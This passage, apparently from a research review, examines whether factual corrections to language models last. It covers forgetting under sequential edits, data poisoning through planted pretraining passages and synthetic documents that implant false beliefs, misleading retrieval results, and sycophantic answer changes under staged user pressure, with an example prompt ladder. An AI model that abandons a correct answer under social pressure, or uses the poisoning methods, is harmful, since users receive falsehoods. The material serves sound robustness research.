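AlphaEdit looks far better than the others, but much of its success depended on the exact wording of the question. When questions were paraphrased, for example from "How old is Benjamin White?" to "What is Benjamin White's age?", accuracy was 16 percentage points lower in Llama 3.1, 56 points lower in Qwen and 93 points lower in DeepSeek-R1. The half-life of over 500 edits is therefore mostly a measure of how long the models keep giving the corrected answer to the original wording.

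A method that barely works can also have a long half-life, because the half-life is calculated from the method's initial accuracy. WISE has a half-life of 82 edits in Llama 3.1, but only 2 percent of its newest edits worked. That 2 percent is based on only 50 answers, one from each check, and the accuracy at each of the oldest ages is based on a single answer.

Some of the edited models broke down altogether. After MEMIT's edits, the two Llama models wrote almost no real words, and one broken model answered a question about a man's age with a row of commas. Such a model has lost much more than its earlier corrections, but the forgetting curve does not separate this breakdown from the loss of old edits, because an edit can reach an age of 400 only in a model that has received more than 400 edits.

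Comparing old and new edits in the same model avoids the problem. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in a model that works with images and text. With fine-tuning, the last quarter of the edits scored considerably higher than the first, which indicates forgetting. With WISE, both quarters scored about equally badly, so forgetting does not explain the low scores.

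ForgetBench's other test used multiple-choice questions about a simulated social network, such as which user followed Bill Gates and shared a post about space exploration.

| Model | MEMIT | WISE | AlphaEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0%; none | 27.6%; 271 | 36.9%; 47 | 55.7%; 202 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0%; none | 25.8%; 311 | 65.7%; 260 | 51.1%; 398 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.0%; 26 | 32.2%; 399 | 69.1%; 315 | 59.4%; 458 |
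| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 7.3%; 10 | 42.5%; 448 | 78.4%; 368 | 75.5%; 403 |

Gu and colleagues suggest that connections between facts give a model more than one way to reach an answer. But each question had four options, so guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time, and WISE did little better than that in three of the four models. Guessing also inflates the half-lives. UltraEdit's newest edits in Llama 3 scored 92 percent, which is 67 points above chance. They had lost half of that advantage once accuracy fell to 58.5 percent, but the half-life formula sets the threshold at 46 percent, half of the original 92. The results don't include an unedited model, which would have been a proper baseline.

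The published consistency scores are hard to interpret. In the test on people's ages, MEMIT's edits to Qwen had a half-life of 5 edits but a temporal consistency of 0.986. If half the edits fail within five later edits, it is hard to see how nearly 99 percent of right answers could survive the next ten edits. Gu and colleagues say that MEMIT's predictions had stopped changing, but under their definition a wrong answer that stays wrong should not count toward the score.

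### Why other tests of long editing look better

UltraEdit's poor results on people's ages contrast with those in *UltraEdit* (2025), the paper that introduced it, which describes stable performance over as many as 2 million edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied why it and similar methods can last so long. For each edit, these methods combine the layer's input and its error signal into one list of numbers, *z*, and standardise it:

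$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z-m_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here *m* and σ are the running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. When Ma and colleagues removed this step, performance collapsed. They also found that edits worked better when others had come before them, because the previous edits had made the running statistics more accurate. They proved that, under certain assumptions, successive changes to the weights become nearly perpendicular and stay limited in size, so they interfere less with one another.

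This suggests that 500 edits may be too few for UltraEdit to stabilize, but it did well on the social-network questions after the same number. The questions about ages differed only in the person's name, which may have made them unusually easy to confuse with one another.

Scoring can also make edits look more durable than they are. Researchers often give the model the correct beginning of an answer, then cut its output to the length of the correct answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let models write their own answers to ordinary questions they had previously got wrong. Single edits succeeded 39 percent of the time on average, compared with about 96 percent under the usual scoring. When the researchers made 1,000 edits in a row, only about 10 percent succeeded. These edits corrected real errors, so the test is closer to a developer's situation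 than most experiments with invented facts.

*WikiBigEdit* (2025) tested updates drawn from real-world changes. ROME and MEMIT deteriorated within the first few hundred updates, and WISE fell back to the accuracy the model had before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning, repeated for each batch of updates, performed as well as or better than the specialised editing methods.

### How the later facts are taught

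Fine-tuning can also destroy earlier corrections, depending on what the training examples look like. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a new set of LoRA weights for each fact and merged it into the model before starting the next.

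The experiment compared two kinds of training data. "Repeated statement" training repeated the same sentence in two formats. "Varied example" training used 24 examples, each of which reworded the fact, asked and answered a question about it, described a consequence, or contrasted it with common knowledge.

The test questions did not appear in the training data. Some asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, for example by deciding whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Answers that only repeated the melting point counted under lenient grading but not under strict grading.

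The gap between the lenient and strict scores shows how often a model could state a fact without applying it. Right after training on a single fact, the gap was 26 to 28 points for models trained on repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points for those trained on varied examples. The pattern held for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and when O'Neill and colleagues trained all of the smaller model's weights instead of using LoRA.

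After the twentieth fact, both models answered questions about the first nineteen. Under strict grading, the model trained on repeated statements got 1 percent right, and the model trained on varied examples got 46 percent. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent.

They also tried distillation, which trains a model to answer without a fact in its prompt as it would with the fact there. Accuracy on earlier facts ended at 13 percent when a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt wrote the training answers. It ended at 27 or 31 percent, depending on the training formula, when the model being trained wrote the answers and the copy supplied the target probabilities. Direct training on varied examples gave a higher accuracy of 46 percent.

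In these runs, every fact in a series had the same kind of training data. Varied examples could therefore have helped either by storing each fact more firmly or by doing less damage to the facts already stored. O'Neill and colleagues separated these explanations with a crossed design. They taught the model one fact with either kind of data, then ten more facts with either kind, and tested the original fact. They repeated this for 24 original facts, with three random starting points each.

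| Data for the original fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the later facts with varied examples instead of repeated statements raised accuracy on the original fact by an average of 37.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Making the same change for the original fact had no clear effect (a drop of 2.4 points, with an interval from −9.2 to 4.1). So careful documents about the arrests may not protect the correction to the bushfire figure if the developer teaches the next ten facts by repeating one sentence.

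These figures are final accuracies, not the share of the initial effect that remained. A fact taught by repetition probably started with a lower strict score, so it may have kept a larger share of it.

The cause may also be the size of the weight changes. Twenty-four training steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this difference. Other work suggests that it matters. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models on English and then Spanish, and found that they forgot less English when the Spanish training used a lower learning rate, which makes each step smaller. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to recall web addresses and found that forgetting depended on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, regardless of how many examples each step used. A fairer comparison of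 training data would therefore ensure that each kind changes the weights by the same amount. O-LoRA, a method that forces successive LoRA updates into more separate directions, did not clearly help.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) is consistent with the idea that richer material does less damage. It introduced new facts through stories and trained models to reason with them. After each of five batches of edits, accuracy on the earlier batches had fallen only modestly. Unlike the crossed design, this test did not vary the material for earlier and later batches separately.

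### Whether a forgotten fact is gone

A model that fails every question about an earlier fact may still store some of it. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the probability, ℓ, that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. They expressed it as a share of the increase that teaching had produced:

$$s = \frac{\ell_{\text{now}}-\ell_{\text{original}}}{\ell_{\text{just taught}}-\ell_{\text{original}}}$$

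An *s* of 1 means that the whole increase in the statement's likelihood remains, and 0 means that the statement is no more likely than before teaching. In 54 cases, each a combination of a fact and a random starting point, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about the fact after it had been taught twenty facts. The median *s* in these cases was 0.69, so most of the gain in likelihood typically remained even though the model could no longer answer the questions.

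Of 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 included material from a fact that the model had learned after the one being asked about. The model seems to have applied recently learned facts to questions about older ones.

General damage to the model explains part of the loss. Even with varied examples, the average score on an unrelated set of maths, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent over the twenty facts. But when O'Neill and colleagues put the taught facts back into that model's prompt, it could still correctly answer 77 percent of the questions that required them.

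The 69 percent figure may overstate how much the models retained. O'Neill and colleagues compared each model with the original, not with a copy that had learned only the other nineteen facts. Learning many odd statements may raise the likelihood a model assigns to odd statements in general. They also did not try to recover the lost answers, and the likelihoods alone do not prove that the facts were recoverable.

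Recovery experiments provide stronger evidence, though they tested facts from pretraining rather than corrections. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, a model learned facts about 100,000 invented people, practised answering questions about them, and then trained on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. The researchers then retrained the model on questions about half of the first group and tested it on the other half. It answered about 96 percent correctly, even when the retraining came after all the training on new people, so the tested facts must still have been in the weights.

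Whether old facts return without retraining can depend on what the new facts are about. Palit and colleagues taught new facts to the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. When the new facts paired invented people with random cities and employers, recall of the old facts dropped and then recovered. When the new facts matched real products with their makers, the old facts did not come back. A car's name hints at a carmaker, so the same shift in the model's internal state kept helping with new answers, and training never reversed it. Removing one specific direction from each weight update worked as a repair in both cases, while removing a random direction had no effect. If the same holds for corrections, a long run of updates that follow a common pattern could hide earlier corrections indefinitely. The evidence so far comes from one pretrained model.

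Knowledge that a model no longer shows in its output does eventually disappear. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. The model almost stopped producing French well before the hundredth step of English-only training, but its internal activity still differed between meaningful French sentences and scrambled ones. That difference began to fade only after about 100 steps. The model recovered its French at once if French text returned to the training data before then, but relearned it much more slowly if the text returned later.

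Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds using an artificial grammar, which let them measure the speeds more precisely. Let η be the learning rate and *t* the number of steps. When the training data keep pushing a weight in one direction, it moves a distance proportional to η*t*. When the pushes vary at random, they partly cancel, and the distance grows only as η√*t*. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. In the experiments, the time taken to lose the old outputs scaled as 1/η, and the time taken to lose the internal representations scaled as 1/η². Halving the learning rate would thus double the time before the outputs change but quadruple the time before the underlying knowledge is lost.

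Psychologists make a similar distinction between what a person has stored and what they can recall. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) treats much forgetting as failed retrieval of a memory that is still there. In Wahlheim and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, belief in a false headline rose again when people no longer recognised its correction, whereas O'Neill's model still assigned the lost statement a higher probability than before. These results can be compared only loosely, because assigning a sentence a higher probability is not the same as reporting that one has seen it, and the participants did not have to learn a known number of other corrections in between.

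### Earlier work on forgetting during pretraining

Researchers measured how models forget new facts before they tested long series of corrections. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. In the main tests, the model saw each passage ten times, 100 steps apart. The probability of the right answer jumped each time the model saw the passage, then fell as it trained on other text.

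They measured the share of the total gain that was left, *R*, and found that it fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

$$R(t_2)-R(t_1) \approx -a\,\log\!\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

By this formula, the model forgets as much of a fact between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula is logarithmic. The constant *a*, which sets the speed of forgetting, was usually smaller when the model had seen paraphrases instead of identical copies. In one 7-billion-weight model, it was 0.21 for paraphrases and 0.25 for copies when the test used the original wording. Forgetting was also slower when each training step covered more text. Chang and colleagues inferred that a model will never learn a fact, however long it trains, unless the fact recurs before the model has lost everything it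 gained from the last encounter.

The benefit of paraphrases seems to conflict with the crossed design, in which how the model learned the original fact made no clear difference. But Chang and colleagues followed each fact with ordinary pretraining text on many subjects, while O'Neill and colleagues followed it with ten more invented facts. Chang and colleagues also measured probabilities instead of usable answers. Better teaching may slow gradual forgetting without protecting a fact from a series of repetitive updates.

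Later studies confirmed the main pattern. *Hubble* (2025) found that models' memory of inserted passages was strongest just after the last insertion and then declined. Models that saw the passages only early in training remembered them less well at the end. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that a model predicted a batch of text best about 25 steps after training on it, then slowly forgot it. A developer who tests a correction one step after training on it may therefore miss the peak and measure retention from too low a starting point.

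Human forgetting is also fast at first and slower later, a pattern that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described in the nineteenth century. In *FOREVER* (2026), a small Qwen model learning a series of tasks forgot about seven times faster in the early stages than later. But ForgetBench's curves varied. MEMIT's collapsed almost at once, AlphaEdit's stayed flat in one model, and some curves for the social-network questions rose with age. The fact-checking experiments can't show whether people's corrected beliefs follow Ebbinghaus's curve, because most tested people after only one or two delays.

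## When new training data or search results repeat the falsehood

A company may update its corrected model on recent web pages, some of which may still contain the Facebook posts about 183 arsonists. Its chatbot may also find those posts when it searches the web before answering. Both expose the model to a contrary cue, so if the model loses the correction as a result, that counts as overriding. A voter who reads a fact-check and then hears politicians repeat the false claim for years is in a similar position.

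### How training settles a conflict between two claims

Because a language model learns to predict text, the frequency of each claim matters. Suppose that a share ρ of the training documents about the fires give the figure as 183 and the rest give it as 24. If *p* is the probability that the model assigns to 183, its average training error is

$$L(p) = -\rho\log p-(1-\rho)\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest when *p* equals ρ, so a model trained long enough on these documents alone would assign 183 a probability equal to its share of the documents. Knowledge from earlier training can keep a real model's probability above or below that share for a while.

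It also matters whether the false claims agree with each other. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, small models slightly resisted random errors once they had 86 million weights. When one false rule produced all the errors, they showed no such resistance at any size. The right answers received between 43.5 and 48.8 percent of the probability, where 50 percent means no preference, and most of the shortfall came from differences in answer length. The models did slightly resist one false rule of another kind, but making a rule more complicated did not increase resistance, so the reason for the difference remains unknown. Still, a hundred posts that all say 183 are probably more likely to undo a correction than a hundred posts that each give a different wrong number.

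The apparent credibility of a source seems to matter less. Slocum and colleagues had a language model rewrite their synthetic documents in four ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed all names and affiliations. These three versions implanted the false facts about equally well. The fourth replaced technical language with everyday language, which lowered belief on some tests. The loss of authority may not have caused that drop, because the rewrite also made the documents more generic, and belief fell most on a test that used technical texts.

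In a separate test, they found evidence that consistent, direct statements matter much more than realism. They started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story in places, mentioned the false fact only vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then compared versions rewritten to correct one fault each.

All the documents in these tests supported the same false fact, so the new training data never set a credible source against a doubtful one. Earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, which Slocum and colleagues cite, suggests that models can learn to rely more on sources that have proved reliable. A model might therefore give a police report more weight than a Facebook post if its training data gave it a reason to distinguish them. People often consider who is speaking, as the response to Trump's reversal on Obama's birthplace suggests, but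 many anonymous pages may influence a model in training as much as a statement from a famous person.

### How much false text it takes

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured how the share of false text in training data affects facts a model has already learned. They paired 52 true answers with plausible false ones, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. They wrote each version in the style of news reports, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and other texts, then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on different mixtures of the true and false texts.

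When 10 percent of the training text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent, they gave it 27 to 33 percent of the time. At 90 or 100 percent, every model gave it more than 55 percent of the time, and the largest reached about 64 percent. Answers that matched neither the true nor the false version usually made up another 25 to 35 percent, whatever the share of false text, so raising that share mainly replaced correct answers with the false one.

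They measured the underlying preference as the difference between two log-probabilities:

$$\Delta LL = \log P(\text{true answer}\mid\text{question})-\log P(\text{false answer}\mid\text{question})$$

A positive value means that the model favours the truth. Preferences often stayed stable for a long stretch of training and then switched quickly. When all the text was false, a shift appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps. These quick switches are another reason to test a correction at several points during an update, and to record this value as well as the answer. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although one might expect well-known facts to be the hardest to dislodge.

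Churina and colleagues also asked about the same facts in Russian after English training. Right answers became rarer in both languages, but answers in English increasingly repeated the planted falsehood, while those in Russian more often matched neither version. Testing a correction in a second language could therefore reveal that right answers had been lost, but it would understate how far the falsehood had replaced them in the training language.

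Researchers could sometimes correct a false answer by copying an internal state from the unpoisoned model into the poisoned one. This worked best in the later layers, and the best intervention corrected 56.8 percent of the false answers. Because the copied state came from a model that still contained the correct information, the result does not show that the poisoned model had retained it.

These doses come from a severe test, because the new training text concerned only the 52 test items, whereas a real update would cover millions of subjects. The models had also learned the true answers in pretraining. Churina and colleagues did not test corrections made by direct editing, which might be lost at a lower dose, since unrelated training already removes edits more easily than it removes most pretrained facts.

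Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used much smaller doses. They trained models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with short passages favouring one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. The passages made up between 0.001 and 0.1 percent of the training tokens. The models then had instruction training that contained none of these passages.

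Graf and colleagues measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted brand than to the same statement with the brand names swapped. The table shows the shift in this rate relative to a model of the same size that never saw the passages. The token counts are based on their training budget of about 40 tokens per weight, and the last column divides the second shift by the first.

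| Model size (weights) | Planted share of text | Planted tokens | Shift before instruction training | Shift after | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points | 60% |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points | 58% |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points | 21% |
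| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points | 3.3 points | 18% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

At the lowest dose, the larger model shifted almost four times as much as the smaller one, but it had also been trained on 20 times as many planted tokens. The number of planted tokens explains the shifts better than their share of the data. A model with 709 million weights shifted by 11.1 points after about 280,000 planted tokens. The smallest model shifted by a similar 9.5 points after 260,000, although planted tokens made up ten times as much of its data. Adding more ordinary text may therefore dilute a falsehood less than the drop in its percentage suggests.

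Instruction training removed most of the planted passages' effect in the larger models. When the passages had no dialogue labels, the largest model's shift went from 18.2 points to slightly below zero. Part of the drop could come from the change in test format, because Graf and colleagues tested each model in the format of the planted passages before instruction training and in a chat format afterwards. Falsehoods learned in pretraining can also decay, which may help a later correction.

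The models in the experiment also had almost no existing preference to overcome, since those that never saw the passages favoured the promoted brand 52 to 55 percent of the time. The same amount of text might do less to change a model's belief in a well-established fact.

### When a search result contradicts the stored answer

Many chatbots use retrieval, in which a search system finds documents related to the question and adds them to the model's context. Retrieval doesn't change a correction in the weights, but if the documents repeat the falsehood, the model's answer may follow either the correction or the documents.

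Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, measured this choice with a score. For a question *q* and a document *c*,

$$M(q,c)=\log P(y_{\text{doc}}\mid q,c)-\log P(y_{\text{mem}}\mid q,c)$$

where the second answer, *y*<sub>mem</sub>, is what the original model gives without a document, and the first, *y*<sub>doc</sub>, is a competing answer. If a post about the fires leads the model to assign 183 a probability of 0.6 and 24 a probability of 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and the model follows the post. A negative score means that it keeps its stored answer.

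A model that always kept its stored answer would reject false posts but also miss real news, so Anand wrote four passages for each fact. One agreed with the stored answer. The other three gave the competing answer, one as a genuine update, one as a false assertion, and one as a false assertion with a false claim of authority. A good model should follow the update and reject the two falsehoods.

To test whether many edits change these choices for unedited facts, Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with either MEMIT or a cautious form of LoRA training, then tested the model on 174 other facts. After the LoRA edits, the model's score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, was unchanged. But the spread of *M* across facts had shrunk by 36 percent for the false passages, which means the model was responding more uniformly to documents it should have treated differently.

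This matters for systems that answer only when the model is confident, because among the quarter of choices on which it was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent after editing. Random changes of the same size to the same layers did almost no harm. LoRA made the model more likely to keep its stored answers and MEMIT made it more likely to follow documents, but both reduced its ability to tell the cases apart by about the same amount.

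Anand then gave the models a search system that returned a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for each question. Accuracy fell from 59.2 percent in the original model to 45.4 percent after the MEMIT edits and 47.1 percent after the LoRA edits. A developer who makes a thousand corrections could therefore make the model easier to mislead about everything else, and checking only the edited facts would not reveal this.

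It is uncertain how far this applies to real corrections. Most of Anand's edits were invented changes from CounterFact, and true corrections may do less damage. In a second model, Mistral 7B, the harm varied more than threefold depending on the order of the edits alone. Real searches also rarely return exactly one good document and two bad ones.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 models choose between conflicting claims when they have no stored answer. The claims concerned invented people, places and organisations, and each was attributed to an invented source. The study measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Most models favoured claims from government agencies over those from newspapers, and claims from newspapers over those from private individuals or social media users.

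Repeating the text reversed this preference, and the repetition mattered much more than the number of people who supported the claim. When the same table of facts appeared twice under the names of two social media users, every model favoured it over a single conflicting table from a government agency, with an average shift of 33.9 points. The shift was nearly as large, 30.0 points, when both copies carried the same user's name, although a second copy from one person adds no evidence. When the table appeared once with both users named above it, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government's version.

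Repetition sways people too, and Schuster and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which it outweighed the credibility of the source. For models, a first step could be to have the search system remove duplicates before the model reads them, though reworded copies are harder to catch. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore their original preferences. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent in one small model.

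The experiment used invented facts, so it doesn't show how well a correction stored in the weights would resist repeated documents. The results do suggest that a source's credibility matters more in a prompt than in training. This is probably because the model can see the source next to the claim when it answers a prompt, but would have to store the connection between them during training.

### Errors that return through generated articles

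Language models also write some of the pages that later searches find. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this with four recent models, without changing their weights. In each round, two copies of a model wrote short articles from 12 pieces of text. Six of these gave a false account of an event and two gave the true one. From the third round on, two more were either articles from the previous round or fresh outside material, depending on the condition. The last two were background that was the same in both conditions.

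After five rounds, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when earlier articles were among the sources, compared with 85 of 96 when they were not. But only 14 articles endorsed the claim when earlier articles were included, compared with 22 when they were not. The models increasingly attributed it to other people. In one case, the false claim placed a NASA briefing in Houston instead of Washington. A model could write that most community posts placed the briefing in Houston without endorsing the claim, but this still passed the wrong city on to the next writer.

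One model, Kimi-K2.6, accounted for six of the seven additional articles containing a false claim, so the increase may depend heavily on which models write the articles. False accounts outnumbered true ones three to one in the outside material, which explains why the claim was already so common without any recycling.

Liu then removed the specific false detail from some of the returned articles, for example by replacing "Houston" with "one location". This made little difference. In the first of two samples, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it when the detail stayed in, and 36 did when Liu removed it. In the second sample, the figure was 36 in both cases. The models could still find the detail in the outside material. Cleaning up a chatbot's own past articles will not protect a correction while the original posts remain among its sources.

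For the bushfire figure, a developer should check whether the model endorses 183 and also whether it repeats the number without correcting it. If the model writes an article that says "many posts put the number at 183" and leaves the matter open, it hasn't endorsed the false figure, but the article adds another copy for the next search or training run to pick up.

### What audits of deployed chatbots can show

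Outside auditors can test the combined effect of search, training updates and company fixes. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18 percent of their answers in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, as more of them began to search the web.

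That change makes the headline figure look somewhat worse than it is. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 18 out of 69, or 26 percent, to 35 percent. Because the chatbots stopped refusing, they gave more false answers, but they also answered more of all the questions without repeating the falsehood, up from 51 to 65 percent.

The average also covers chatbots with very different rates. According to Euronews (2025), Claude repeated falsehoods in 10 percent of its answers in August 2025 and ChatGPT in 40 percent. Perplexity's rate rose from zero in 2024 to 46 percent, while the rate for Mistral's chatbot stayed at 37 percent.

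By January 2026 the overall rate was lower, at just over 28 percent for 11 chatbots and ten false claims (NewsGuard, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). Results were more encouraging still in August 2026, when the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia and put them to six chatbots and four search engines (Huo, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The testers asked, for example, why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026).

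These figures cannot show whether corrections last. The audits use false claims that are spreading at the time, so the claims change from round to round. A higher rate may mean that the chatbots got worse, that the new claims were more convincing, or that more websites repeated them. None of the audits followed a single false claim over time or checked whether it came back after a company had fixed it.

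In an audit of that kind, researchers would keep asking the same questions for a year or more and record the date of each fix and model update. They would ask every question with web search on and off, where the product allows it, to find out whether search results or a change to the model had brought the falsehood back. For comparison, they would also need to test some false claims that nobody had corrected, because a falsehood can also disappear from a chatbot's answers when websites stop repeating it.

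## When a user or other agents contradict the correction

The user, or other AI agents working with the model, can also contradict a correction. Someone who remembers the Facebook posts may tell a chatbot that its figure of 24 is wrong. If the model then switches to 183, this user has received the false figure, even though the model's weights still hold the correction and the next conversation starts afresh. A developer can test how much contradiction a correction withstands by starting with a mild prompt and adding pressure in steps.

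| Step | Example for the bushfire figure |
|---|---|
| Mention the old answer in passing | "Facebook was full of posts about 183 arsonists. How many people did police charge over fires allegedly lit on purpose?" |
| Express doubt | "That doesn't sound right. Are you sure?" |
| Assert the old answer | "I think it was 183." |
| Claim authority | "I worked on the official inquiry, and it was 183." |
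| Add a unanimous group | "Six other assistants answered this question. All of them said 183." |

Each step needs a control, because a model that answers the same question twice may change its answer anyway. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation with the user's objection and again with that line deleted. If *r* is the share of replays of question *i* in which the model abandons its first answer, the effect of the objection over *N* questions is

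$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_{i,\text{objection}}-r_{i,\text{control}}\right)$$

On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26 percent of the time even when the user didn't object. A simple count of changed answers would therefore include changes that the user's objections didn't cause.

### Mentioning the old answer in passing

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, built a test of the mildest challenge to a correction. They used CounterFact, a collection of mostly invented changes to real facts. One edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. For each of 21,782 edits, they searched the public database Wikidata for words linked to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. They kept words that were rare in the collection and close in meaning to the term they were linked to,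 such as "FIBA" for basketball, and had GPT-4o mini write a sentence of at most 20 words around each. A second set of sentences used the subject or one of the answers instead of a linked word.

The edited model read one of these sentences and then completed the statement about Jordan. An edit succeeded only if the model's next 50 tokens included the new answer and left out the old one.

When the preceding sentence contained the old answer, the average success rate across editing methods fell from about 85 to 53 percent in Llama 3 and from about 79 to 48 percent in Mistral. The average relative fall was 38.2 percent in Llama 3 and 40.4 percent in Mistral. MEMIT's edits to Llama 3 did worse than average, falling from 90.9 to 46.4 percent. The two existing methods whose edits held up best in Llama 3 had also ruined much of the model's general ability.

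Part of the fall may come from strict scoring, since a reply that gave the new answer but also repeated the old one counted as a failure. But sentences that only hinted at the old answer, like the one about FIBA, still lowered Llama 3's success by 16.5 percent.

Sentences related to the old answer weakened the corrections more when they came from the user. In a variant of the test with shorter replies, MEMIT's edits succeeded 86.5 percent of the time after such a sentence in plain text, and 73.9 percent after the same sentence in a user's message. With random sentences, the rate fell only from 92.4 to 87.4 percent, so the chat format explains some of the difference but not all of it. Developers should therefore test corrections in the format their users will see.

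Most of these edits were false, so the distracting sentence agreed with everything else the model had learned about Jordan. A true correction may withstand contradiction better.

The task itself can also contain a falsehood. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, added wrong equations to maths questions that models could otherwise solve. Accuracy fell by 13 to 66 percent, depending on the model. Even with a system prompt instruction to correct any errors they were given, the models' accuracy still fell by 10 to 72 percent. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o mini, and newer models may do better.

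### Expressing doubt

Studies of knowledge editing often use two doubt prompts that Xinbei Ma and colleagues devised in 2024. In the first, the user repeats the new answer, objects that it "can't be" right, says the true answer is clearly something else, and asks the model to rethink, without naming the old answer. In the second, the user asks "Really?" and asserts the old answer. The second prompt then adds an apology, as if the model had already given way, so it tests much more than doubt.

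In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) tested both prompts on 150 CounterFact edits. The table shows how often each model still gave the new answer.

| Method | GPT2-XL, first prompt | GPT2-XL, second prompt | Llama 2, first prompt | Llama 2, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact stated in the prompt | 4% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| ROME | 33% | 14% | 1% | 23% |
| ActAdd | 82% | 81% | 83% | 98% |
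| SAKE | 99% | 99% | 92% | 99% |

Cao and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT2-XL. ROME's edits survived the first prompt 36 percent of the time and the second 7 percent. MEMIT's edits survived them 25 and 3 percent of the time. Both methods had similarly poor results on Llama 2.

It is hard to say which prompt is tougher. The second did more damage in GPT2-XL, and the first did more in Llama 2. In Llama 2, fine-tuned edits survived the first prompt 1 percent of the time and the second 66 percent of the time. Scialanga and colleagues note that the first prompt is repetitive and often makes models repeat it. A model that repeats the prompt fails the test even if it has not returned to its old belief, because the score counts only the new answer.

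ActAdd and SAKE leave the weights alone and change the model's internal activity as it answers. ActAdd adds a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model from the old answer towards the new one. For SAKE, the researchers record the model's last internal state, *h*, on about 100 paraphrases of the fact, once when the model is about to give the old answer and once when it is about to give the new one. They then compute a matrix *A* and a vector *b* so that

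$$m(h)=Ah+b$$

gives the first set of states the same average and spread as the second. When a new prompt is similar enough to the edited fact, the system replaces *h* with *m*(*h*).

This happens after the model has processed the user's objection, which helps explain why the objection has so little effect. The same design would presumably make the model ignore good evidence from a user too, but neither study tested that.

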